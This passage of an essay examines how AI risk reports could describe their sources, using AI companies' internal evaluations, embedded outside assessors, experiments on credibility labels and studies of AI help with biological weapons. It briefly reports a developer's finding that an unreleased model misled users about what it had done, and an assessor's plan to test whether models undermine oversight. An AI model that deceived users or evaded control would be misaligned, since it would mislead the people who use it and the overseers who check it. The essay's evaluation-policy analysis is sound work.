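Suppose a panel then writes "Developers report that newer AI models deceive users more often" and cites Reuters. The sentence presents a comparison of two models as a trend, and its readers would not know which company made the claim, which model it concerned, or that the company never released that model. In the International AI Safety Report, the reference would have no asterisk because Reuters is not an AI company, even though the claim came from OpenAI.

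An analyst following ICD 206 would cite the Journal, which is closer to the original source, and could add this descriptor:

> The source is an interview that OpenAI's head of safety systems gave to The Wall Street Journal in September 2026. OpenAI ran the tests on its own unreleased model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and compared it with an earlier model. "Deception" here means the model did not always tell users truthfully what it had done. We have not seen the tests or the scores, and we know of no outside evaluator who has confirmed them.

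The cancellation makes the claim more believable, because OpenAI gave up launching a model that was better than its earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But the cancellation doesn't show how much deception increased.

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model. If a model does so badly in evaluations that its developer shelves it, there may be less public evidence about it than about a model that passes. A panel that relies on system cards could therefore miss some of the worst results.

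### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators can fill some of these gaps if a company gives them access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

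Under the terms described in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that it has defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is generous, because METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas a bank cannot send its inspectors away.

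Three weeks after the announcement, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

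Readers can follow part of the reasoning. Using an index of benchmark scores, METR calculated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. It also reported that other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

Readers can't follow all of the evidence behind an evaluation when its full results are not published. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a reasonable safety concern, but the redactions would also suit a company that wanted to protect its lead, and readers can't tell how much each motive mattered. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it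 could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

METR wrote that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" in this assessment, which was broader than the redaction terms Anthropic had announced in October. METR's staff had started work on 12 August, two months before the announcement, so an earlier agreement may have applied. An analyst who copied the terms from Anthropic's announcement would have described this report's redaction terms wrongly.

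METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up the company's work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible but left out this uncertainty, much as the public version of the 2017 election assessment left out caveats about voting systems.

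METR has criticized Anthropic despite having access. In May, METR (2026) wrote of a section in the company's February risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", partly because of the sample size and framing of a survey about model use. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

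### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced a similar programme with more limited access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors published them. Such a delay makes sense when an assessor finds a way around a safeguard, because criminals could use it until OpenAI closes it. But a new report may then describe a test from months earlier, so a descriptor should include both the test date and the publication date.

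Publication terms differ between assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control. OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms.

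Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, due to start in early December, of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models. Under these terms, it could not have published results from testing the unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

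Goodfire will study what happens inside OpenAI's models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Calling both Goodfire and Apollo "independent assessors" would hide this difference between them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Researchers at Nightingale also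 said the limits on access could leave Apollo without a definite answer, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

### Six facts that a descriptor needs

For an unpublished evaluation, a descriptor needs to cover who ran the test, who paid for it, which version of the model it covered, what access the testers had, who could edit the report, and what is missing from the public version. The table gives these facts for three of the cases. Tokens are the units of text in which AI companies measure and sell the use of their models.

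| Fact | OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | METR's November report on Anthropic | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | OpenAI | METR, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks | Transluce, with staff whom OpenAI must approve |
| Who paid | OpenAI | METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
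| Which model | An unreleased model | No single model, since the subject was the company's rate of progress | A handful, including at least one internal model |
| What access | Presumably complete | About 15 interviews, and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use | The models' raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Who could edit the report | OpenAI chose what to tell the Journal, which chose what to print | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions |
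| What is withheld | Apparently the tests and their scores | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative | All results on internal-only models, and any redactions |

The model version is easy to overlook. METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 did not specify the version tested, which was "gpt-5-thinking". Sato, replying for METR on the forum LessWrong, agreed that it should have. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has also let outside evaluators test early checkpoints (versions saved during training), so the version they tested may differ from the one the public can use.

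Redactions also vary in how much they matter. Sato listed what METR had removed from the GPT-5 evaluation, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it had affected the conclusions. In the November report on Anthropic, the redactions covered much of the most important evidence. A descriptor that said only "the company redacted parts of this report" would make the two look equally incomplete.

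Companies can keep information out of a public report without leaving a visible redaction. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first wrote a private report for each participating company. It wrote the public report only after the companies had approved which non-public information it could disclose. Readers need to be told about this process because the public report wouldn't show where a company had refused disclosure.

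Evaluators increasingly publish these facts, so an analyst can often copy them. METR's November report opens with a summary of the redactions, and Apollo negotiated the right to explain the conditions of its work, a practice it calls "meta-transparency". In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had informed a conclusion.

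### Standards for reporting evaluations

Developers could provide more of this information in their system cards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone cause harm with chemical or biological agents. Its three lead authors first worked separately, each building on an earlier checklist and noting common shortcomings in recent system cards. They later revised the standard after comments from specialists. A system card earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and no points for the rest.

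The score measures how well a developer reports a test, not how safe the model is, so a developer that fully described an alarming result would score well. Two system cards with the same score may omit different things, so a descriptor should name the missing information instead of quoting the score.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares STREAM with three system cards from the spring of 2025, partly to find changes that would noticeably improve readers' understanding of the results. The sample is small and all three cards came out before STREAM, so the comparison can serve as a baseline but can't show whether developers have followed the standard since.

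STREAM doesn't cover tests for deception, such as those OpenAI ran on GPT-6.1 Astra, and it isn't designed to describe the terms on which a company admits outside evaluators. Transluce plans to describe those terms using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. A panel that cites an embedded evaluator's report would need to know both how the test worked and what the company allowed the evaluator to see and publish.

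## What experiments say about source labels and readers

Even if a panel states all these facts about an evaluation, its readers may be no better informed, because they may skip the descriptor or overreact to it. A good label would reduce their trust in weak evidence without much reducing their trust in strong evidence. Most experiments test only whether trust changes at all. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on source descriptors like those in ICD 206, so the evidence comes from studies of simpler labels on preprints, drug trials, news sites and policy reports.

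### Telling laypeople that a paper is a preprint

Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle (2022), in *Caution, Preprint!*, tested whether nonscientists trust preprints less than peer-reviewed articles. In four experiments, participants read short descriptions of five findings, such as that poverty drains people's attention, and rated the credibility of each from 1 to 7. The researchers randomly labelled the findings as preprints or peer-reviewed articles and varied how much explanation they gave.

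The table gives the average ratings. The effect size, d, is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. Researchers commonly call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| What participants learned about the preprints | Participants | Rating as reviewed articles | Rating as preprints | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that they were preprints | 204 in Germany | 4.24 | 4.09 | 0.18 (not significant) |
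| Only that they were preprints | 466 in the US | 4.73 | 4.58 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| A paragraph about peer review and preprints | 113 German students | 4.15 | 3.67 | 0.70 |
| That preprints are not peer reviewed | 727 in the US, shared with the next two rows | 4.65 | 4.42 | 0.21 |
| A three-sentence explanation, supposedly by the preprints' authors | As above | 4.65 | 4.39 | 0.25 |
| The same explanation with no stated author | As above | 4.65 | 4.31 | 0.33 |

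The word "preprint" alone made little difference, while the explanatory paragraph lowered the German students' ratings by about half a point. The American results are less clear. Telling people that preprints are not peer reviewed, without saying what peer review is, worked about as well as the three-sentence explanation. Even the difference between this short statement and the bare word could be chance, because the margins of error around the two estimates, 0.14 and 0.21, overlap almost completely. No experiment randomly assigned people to see either the bare word or the explanation, which would have tested the difference directly.

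Wingen and colleagues also excluded people who twice failed questions about what they had read. In the last experiment, only 739 of 1,051 recruits passed. The results therefore describe attentive readers and may not apply to an official who skims a report.

The participants lowered their ratings, as the researchers expected, but this doesn't show that they became better judges. All five findings had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, so the experiment included no bad preprints and couldn't test whether a label helps readers separate good ones from bad ones.

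Other researchers have found that explanations have less effect. In an experiment described in Lab Manager's *People Don’t Know What a Preprint Is. Here’s Why That Matters*, readers of a news story were equally certain of a study whether or not the story called it a preprint and mentioned the lack of peer review. Three quarters of them could not define "preprint" properly. Alice Fleerackers, one of the researchers, said in the University of Georgia's *What is a preprint?* that the label "doesn't seem to move the needle", even with a brief definition. In a later study of over 1,700 US adults, only 17 percent of those who weren't students showed some understanding of the term, according to The Publication Plan's *What do the public think of preprints?* (2025). Adding a definition to the article helped students but hardly anyone else.

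Those disclosures were perhaps too easy to miss, so Wicke, Ratcliff and colleagues (2025), in *Preprints in COVID-19 news coverage*, gave 837 students and 431 other US adults an article with a fuller one. Both groups noticed it, but it did not directly change their trust in the article or the scientists, or their intention to get a booster vaccine. These outcomes differ from the one Wingen and colleagues measured, since a reader can doubt a finding and still trust the scientists who reported it. Many people had also probably made up their minds about vaccines by October 2021, when the researchers surveyed the adults.

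### Declared funding, even on rigorous trials

Researchers have studied labels about money more, mostly in medicine. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published the best-known experiment in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012. The surgeon David Gorski quotes the paper's methods and results at length in a Science-Based Medicine blog post, *News flash doctors aren't all compliant pharma drones*.

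Kesselheim and colleagues invented three drugs and wrote abstracts for trials of each, with high, moderate or low rigour. Each abstract either did not mention funding, named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) as the funder, or named a drug company as the funder and said the lead author had financial ties to it. Each of 269 physicians read three abstracts, which together covered all three levels of rigour and all three funding statements.

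The physicians recognized the better trials and were more willing to prescribe drugs that had done well in them. But the odds that a physician had confidence in the results were 29 percent lower when a trial stated that it had company funding than when it had no funding statement. If half the physicians would have been confident without the statement, about 42 percent would be confident with it. The physicians were also about half as willing to prescribe a drug tested in a company-funded trial as one tested in an NIH-funded trial.

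Kesselheim said in a statement carried by Medical Xpress (2012) that physicians had downgraded industry-funded research "similarly for high-quality studies and low-quality studies". This is the best experimental support for the objection that labels stigmatize industry research. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) at Harvard noted that the result worried the researchers, who thought a trial's methods should matter more than its funding.

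Some discount may have been rational. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* points out that a company can withhold data or leave unfavourable trials unpublished, and an abstract won't reveal either. But the discount should probably have been smaller for rigorous trials than for weaker studies. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) pooled 25 years of medical meta-studies. Among observational studies, in which researchers don't control who gets a treatment, industry sponsorship multiplied the odds of a significant result by 22. The difference was much smaller among randomized trials.

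Two later experiments found no clear discount. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) showed 354 French general practitioners one abstract each from a set of 75 real industry-funded trials. Compared with no disclosure, naming the funder raised average confidence in the conclusions by 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and naming both the funder and the authors' conflicts of interest lowered it by 0.4. Neither difference was statistically significant. But the researchers designed the trial to detect only large effects, and the second result is compatible with a fall of up to 1.3 points.

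Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, had 395 Dutch psychiatrists assess an invented trial of an antipsychotic drug. They rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10 when the abstract disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet they tended to agree that company funding makes results less valid, giving that statement 6.9 out of 10 on average. They found the trial less credible when the new drug did well, so they were reading sceptically, but they didn't apply their general view of funding to the abstract.

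The most likely explanation for the conflict is that the American physicians were paying attention to funding. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), they knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosure. Neither the French nor the Dutch doctors knew the purpose of their experiment. The Americans also read three abstracts, whereas the others read only one, and the funding statements varied across the three, which made the differences hard to miss.

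Disclosures also seem to matter outside surveys. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* reports that after journals changed their policies to make authors disclose conflicts, other researchers cited those authors' earlier articles less often. Barrios and colleagues also describe a study by Leuz and colleagues, in which disclosing a conflict made an article 7 to 16.5 percent less likely to be included in a list of important research for family physicians. That is a much smaller penalty than the American physicians reported.

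### Reliability ratings beside news links

An experiment that asks people to rate a source makes them think about it. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) instead tested labels during people's ordinary browsing. They used NewsGuard, a browser extension that puts a coloured shield beside links to news sites. Its journalists score each site from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether it corrects errors. Sites that score 60 or more get a green shield, and lower-scoring sites get a red one.

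In May and June 2020 the researchers encouraged a random group of US adults to install the extension. They surveyed 3,337 people before and after, and 968 of them also shared their browsing records. After three to four weeks the shields had made no detectable difference, on average, to how much unreliable news people read or how likely they were to believe false claims about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The experiment was large enough to detect small effects, of about 9 percent of a standard deviation for browsing.

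The shields may have helped one group, the tenth of participants who had read the least reliable news. The average score of the sites they visited rose by 5.4 percent while the shields were on and by 8.6 percent in the two weeks after the free version ended. This group had only about 100 people, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, so the result needs repeating.

The shields also had little to correct, because more than 65 percent of participants had visited no unreliable news site in the weeks before the experiment. The typical participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages, one of the places where the shields appear. A reader of the International AI Safety Report 2026 would see labels far more often, since more than a third of its first 150 references have an asterisk. It is unclear whether frequent exposure would teach people to use a label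 or to ignore it.

Aslett and colleagues also warn that labels may affect how people judge unlabeled items. They cite a 2020 study by Pennycook and colleagues, who found that putting warnings on some false headlines made readers think the headlines without warnings were more accurate. If this also happens with references, putting an asterisk on other industry papers but not on the AlphaFold 3 article could make readers trust that article more than if the list had no asterisks.

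### What reasons might add to a bare mark

Readers have to work out for themselves what a bare mark means, and they often get it wrong. The PLOS blog Absolutely Maybe reports on a study in which some readers took "preprint" to mean "complete and credible" information that would soon appear in print, which is the opposite of what people who use the label intend. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that readers doubted headlines with that label even when the headlines were true or written by a person, because they assumed that AI had done all the work. A descriptor could specify which part the AI did.

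Reasons can also raise trust, which a warning mark is unlikely to do. The best evidence for this comes from the main experiment by Barrios and colleagues, who surveyed economists and 1,500 US adults. Participants read about a finding, said how much they believed it, learned of a possible conflict of interest and said how this changed their trust. On average, a conflict reduced trust in economics papers by about 30 percent, but the details mattered a great deal:

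| What participants learned about the data or the author's fee | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| The data were public | Up 4 percent |
| The data were proprietary | Down 20 percent |
| The company that supplied the data had given up its right to review the paper | Up 12 percent |
| The company had kept its right to review the paper | Down 52 percent |
| An interested company had paid the author a $10,000 consulting fee | Down 37 percent |
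| An interested company had paid the author a $1 million consulting fee | Down 44 percent |

A label such as "company data" would apply equally to the papers in the second, third and fourth rows, although participants reacted to them very differently. A developer's right to redact METR's or Apollo Research's reports raises the same issue. A hundredfold increase in the fee mattered much less to participants. An analyst with room for only one detail might therefore do better to say who controlled the data and the text than how much was paid.

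The exact percentages may not be reliable. Participants chose from seven verbal answers, which the researchers converted to numbers, counting "somewhat" as a 20 percent change and "seriously" as 50 percent. Participants also knew the survey was about conflicts of interest, and only 18 percent of the leading economists and 8 percent of the others responded. The experiment suggests that reasons matter, but no group saw a bare mark in place of the details, so it did not compare the two directly.

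Readers' backgrounds affect how they respond to a reason for doubting a source. When an author had received $1 million in consulting fees connected with a financial trading strategy, trust fell by 36 percent among economists who study industries and by 15 percent among financial economists. The financial economists may have known better how little such fees affect research, or they may have been lenient about conflicts like their own. Similarly, an official who used to work for an AI developer might give little weight to a descriptor that alarms a colleague.

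A descriptor takes longer to read than a mark, so more people may skip it, and adding words doesn't always help. In the last experiment by Wingen and colleagues, compared with the plain statement, the three-sentence explanation made people less likely to think that anyone had strictly checked the findings, but it hardly changed their credibility ratings. These are reasons for a panel to use short descriptors in ordinary language, such as "the company tested its own model and has not published the data".

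### Officials as readers

A few experiments have studied government officials. Doberstein (2016), in *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, tested how policy staff judge research from different sources. According to UBC Okanagan's *Do think tanks matter?* (2016), changing only the named source of a report changed how credible government analysts in British Columbia found it. The analysts trusted academics more than think tanks and advocacy groups. Doberstein found similar results in three other Canadian provinces, and worried that analysts were taking shortcuts and "giving academics a free pass".

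Officials can thus react strongly to a source's name, which isn't always helpful. For example, readers could have given the ransomware paper undeserved credit because it had MIT's name on it. Doberstein didn't test whether a descriptor would correct this.

Even irrelevant facts about a source can affect readers. Hawkins's *International Diffusion of Development Knowledge* describes a trial that varied who invited more than 2,000 Peruvian officials to look at a website summarizing research. The officials showed much more interest when the invitation came from American students than when it came from Peruvian students, though the research was the same. In two experiments, Sparks and Wagner's *Audience perceptions of government documents as news sources* (2025) found that news audiences considered messages more credible when they were attributed to government or elite sources. A panel that writes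 "according to Europol" may therefore be increasing readers' trust as well as informing them, and should say if Europol's evidence is secret.

The results for physicians probably apply only partly to officials. Both groups are busy professionals who often read summaries, but physicians could judge a drug trial's methods and weigh them against its funding. Few officials could do the same for a test of whether a chatbot helps novices grow a virus, so they may depend more on the label and discount a rigorous company test even further. Officials, particularly those with scientific advisers, may also know terms such as "preprint" better than the results for the public suggest.

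Nearly all these experiments also gave people a short text and then asked how credible it was. An official reading an AI assessment sees hundreds of references and isn't asked to judge any of them, so the experiments probably overstate how often officials would notice a label. They also can't show how officials would react to a labelled source cited by a respected panel. Some might assume that the panel had already allowed for the source's weaknesses.

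A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could give officials the same passage about AI risk with a plain reference number, an asterisk or a descriptor, and vary the strength of its source. The descriptor would be working if it widened the gap in trust between strong and weak sources more than the asterisk did. Recruiting enough officials would be harder. Wingen and colleagues needed about 180 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.3, so the six groups in this design would take about 1,080 officials, and comparing the gaps reliably would take more. A panel could start with a smaller trial among the government staff who already comment on its drafts, and ask them a week later which claims they would repeat to a minister.

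## Source descriptors in an AI risk report: a worked draft and the objections

The draft below is only an illustration of the source descriptors a panel could test on officials. It applies ICD 206 to a short passage of the International AI Safety Report 2026 on whether AI helps people acquire biological weapons. The passage is a useful test because a serious finding depends on very few sources, two of which are companies' tests of their own products.

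### The passage and its sources

In the passage, Bengio and colleagues contrast the "real-world uplift study" in Anthropic's system card (reference 33\*), which found that AI helped substantially, with two earlier studies that found little or no effect (556, 557\*). They cite reference 543 for the weaknesses of the earlier studies, and mention a study with funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that had no results yet (558).

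One of the two earlier studies, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the research institute RAND, asked teams of researchers to play attackers and write plans. The other, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested the company's model GPT-4. Reference 543, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), critiques the research on AI and biological risk.

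### The passage rewritten

Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, and the draft keeps to that limit. It omits the web addresses that would complete each endnote, and also classification marks, which a public report doesn't need.

> Evidence on whether AI helps people acquire biological weapons is mixed. In a test of its own models, Anthropic found that plans by people using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 percent on average, against 25 percent for people with only the internet.¹ Every participant still made critical errors. Two earlier studies, by the research institute RAND² and by OpenAI,³ found no statistically significant effect. They had few participants and tested models that are now outdated.⁴
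>
> Endnotes
>
> 1. Anthropic; "System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4"; 2025; pp. 93–94. Groups of 8 to 10 hired participants wrote plans in up to two days and did no laboratory work. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.
> 2. Mouton and colleagues, RAND Corporation; RRA2977-2; "The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks"; 2024; p. 1. Fifteen teams of three wrote attack plans, eleven with a chatbot from summer 2023. Differences in skill between the teams may have hidden any effect.
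> 3. OpenAI; "Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation"; 31 January 2024. OpenAI tested its own model, GPT-4, on 50 biologists and 50 students. It published one of the five tasks. The test could detect only very large effects.
> 4. Peppin and colleagues; "The Reality of AI and Biorisk"; 2025; pp. 763–771. This review dates from December 2024, before Anthropic's test. Three of its authors, Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor, also helped write the International AI Safety Report.
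>
> Appended reference
>
> Frontier Model Forum; "Latest from the FMF: Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges"; 2025. We include it for its account of a study whose results have not yet been reported.
>
> Source summary statement
>
> Our main evidence is Anthropic's test, the only one of the three with a large effect. Anthropic calls such written tests "substantially weaker proxies" for real events. The two earlier studies do not contradict it, because they tested older models and could have missed a moderate effect. Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing their own product, and outsiders cannot fully repeat either test. A company might play down such a danger, or stress it to appear careful. None of the three studies included laboratory work, so we cannot say whether a better plan makes a working weapon more likely. The results of another study of novices, with some industry funding,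 have not yet been reported.

### The choices behind the draft

The draft names Anthropic in the text, as ICD 206 recommends. It drops "real-world" because the participants only wrote plans. It also replaces "substantial assistance" with the two scores, so readers can judge whether the help was substantial.

The draft omits Anthropic's risk limits because they show how much risk the company would accept, and the passage is about how much the model helped. Anthropic had decided that risk would stay acceptable if a model raised scores to no more than 2.8 times those of the internet group, and that a model would add significant risk at 5 times. Claude Opus 4 raised them to 2.53 times, which was acceptable but close enough to the 2.8 limit that the company could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards. A panel with room for twenty more words could reasonably include these limits.

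The descriptors for the two earlier studies explain why their results are weak evidence of safety, because readers can easily take "no statistically significant effect" to mean "no effect". In OpenAI's test, GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but OpenAI concluded that the model might help experts find information about biological threats.

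In the RAND study, who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. Partway through, the researchers added a team with long chatbot experience because some other teams were struggling to get past the safety features. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the added team's average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams.

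Reference 543 shares authors with the International AI Safety Report. This is no sign of wrongdoing, because the field is small and has few specialists, but without a descriptor that says so, readers might take the review for an outside opinion. A stricter panel could omit the descriptor, since readers can see the studies' weaknesses in the studies themselves.

The Frontier Model Forum's page has no results, so no judgement can depend on it. ICD 206 puts such sources in the appended list. The draft still mentions the unfinished study in the summary statement because its results may change the conclusion.

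A panel would need to add a sentence on which of its writers have expertise in biology, which the directive calls for in a summary statement. It would also need to add a saved copy of the system card. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, links to a different copy of the card from the one Bengio and colleagues cite. It places the trial on pages 92 and 93, a page earlier than the draft's endnote does.

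### What descriptors would cost

The rewritten passage has 77 words, 12 fewer than the original, because the unfinished study is now in the notes. The four descriptors add 102 words and the summary statement 114, so the information about the sources is almost three times as long as the passage. That may be worthwhile for a finding about biological weapons, but it would be too much for every paragraph.

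A 25-word descriptor for each of the 1,451 references would add about 36,000 words to the 220-page report, or 73 pages at 500 words a page. If each source took half an hour to read and describe, the work would take about 726 hours, or about three eight-hour days for each of 30 writers.

Even this is an underestimate, because one source may support several claims. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card at least eight times in their section on biological and chemical risks. Some of these citations concern safeguards or chemical risks, so a description of the planning trial would not help with them.

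The panel could instead describe only the sources behind its main findings. Sixty descriptors, roughly four for each of the report's 16 sections, would take 1,500 words and about 30 hours. Adding a 120-word summary statement to each section would take another 1,920 words and, at two hours per statement, another 32 hours.

Writers could choose the sixty by asking whether a finding depends on the source. Without Anthropic's trial, no human study in this passage would support the claim of substantial help. Most of the 1,451 references would not qualify, because they support background facts or repeat what other sources show.

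The table compares this design with a type label on every reference, such as "preprint" or "company document", and with a combination of the two. Each label is assumed to have two words and take a minute to assign.

| | Type label on every reference | Descriptors and summary statements for main findings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words added | 2,900 | 3,400 | 6,300 |
| Writers' time | 24 hours | 62 hours | 86 hours |
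| What readers learn about Anthropic's trial | It appears in a company document | Anthropic tested its own models on people who only wrote plans | The same, plus the document type |
| What readers learn about a minor source | Its type | Nothing | Its type |

Type labels alone would take little work, but they would not have corrected the phrase "real-world uplift study". Descriptors alone would leave almost 1,400 references unmarked, and readers might assume that those were the sound ones. Using both would add about 13 pages and take each of 30 writers roughly three hours. This seems the best of the three options if the panel has the time and space. If it doesn't, descriptors for the main findings should come first.

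### When the evidence changes

A descriptor may go out of date soon after publication. The International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026. On 18 February, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published what is apparently the unfinished study, a trial with 153 novices, as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The last sentence of the draft's summary statement would have been false within weeks.

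The novices worked alone in a laboratory for eight weeks on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. Half could use AI models as well as the internet, and half had only the internet. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. A panel would have to add this result and a descriptor such as:

> The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for this preprint and sat on the board that approved publication. Only 9 of 153 novices finished the core tasks.

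A label can also go out of date even if the research hasn't changed. The review by Peppin and colleagues was a preprint in December 2024, but by the time Bengio and colleagues cited it, it had appeared in conference proceedings.

Writers can reduce the problem by limiting descriptors to facts that won't change, such as who ran a test, on how many people and with which model. Facts that may change, such as whether a paper has passed peer review, fit better in the type label, which the panel can correct in the online version without rewriting anything else. Every label should be dated so that readers of an old printed copy know how far to trust it.

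Somebody must still look for withdrawals and new results. At five minutes per source, a monthly check would take five hours for sixty sources and about 121 hours for all 1,451. The International AI Safety Report already publishes updates between editions, and a panel could use these to announce the changes that affect a main finding.

### Labels in place of appraisal

Readers may judge a study by its label without asking whether its results are convincing. "Randomized controlled trial" sounds much more reliable than "company test with groups of 8 to 10", so a reader might wrongly conclude from the later trial that AI gives novices no help, and wrongly ignore Anthropic's result.

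The later trial does not rule out that AI helps. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers later pooled results from all the tasks, they estimated AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

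Anthropic's groups were small, but their scores differed by 38 points. Each score has a margin of 13 points, and Anthropic doesn't explain what the margin measures. If it is a standard error, the gap is about twice its own standard error, near the usual borderline for ruling out chance. If it is the spread of scores among participants, chance is a very poor explanation for the gap.

The two results are also compatible, because Anthropic measured how well people planned, while Hong and colleagues measured what people could do in hands-on laboratory work. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show techniques that are hard to describe in words.

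The panel still has to appraise the studies and explain its conclusions in the text, because a descriptor can't convey all of this. But a descriptor can include the one or two facts that matter most to the appraisal. For example, "Only 9 of 153 novices finished the core tasks" shows the trial's main weakness, which "randomized controlled trial" leaves out. The writer has to open the study to find that number, which gives some protection against stock phrases.

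### Company research that may be the only evidence

If labels make officials distrust companies' research, those officials may dismiss the best evidence available. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for trials of this kind at seven AI companies and listed only Anthropic's. It apparently left out older work, since OpenAI had tested GPT-4 the year before, but recent trials were rare. An official who discounted Anthropic's test as industry research would have had only two studies, both of outdated models.

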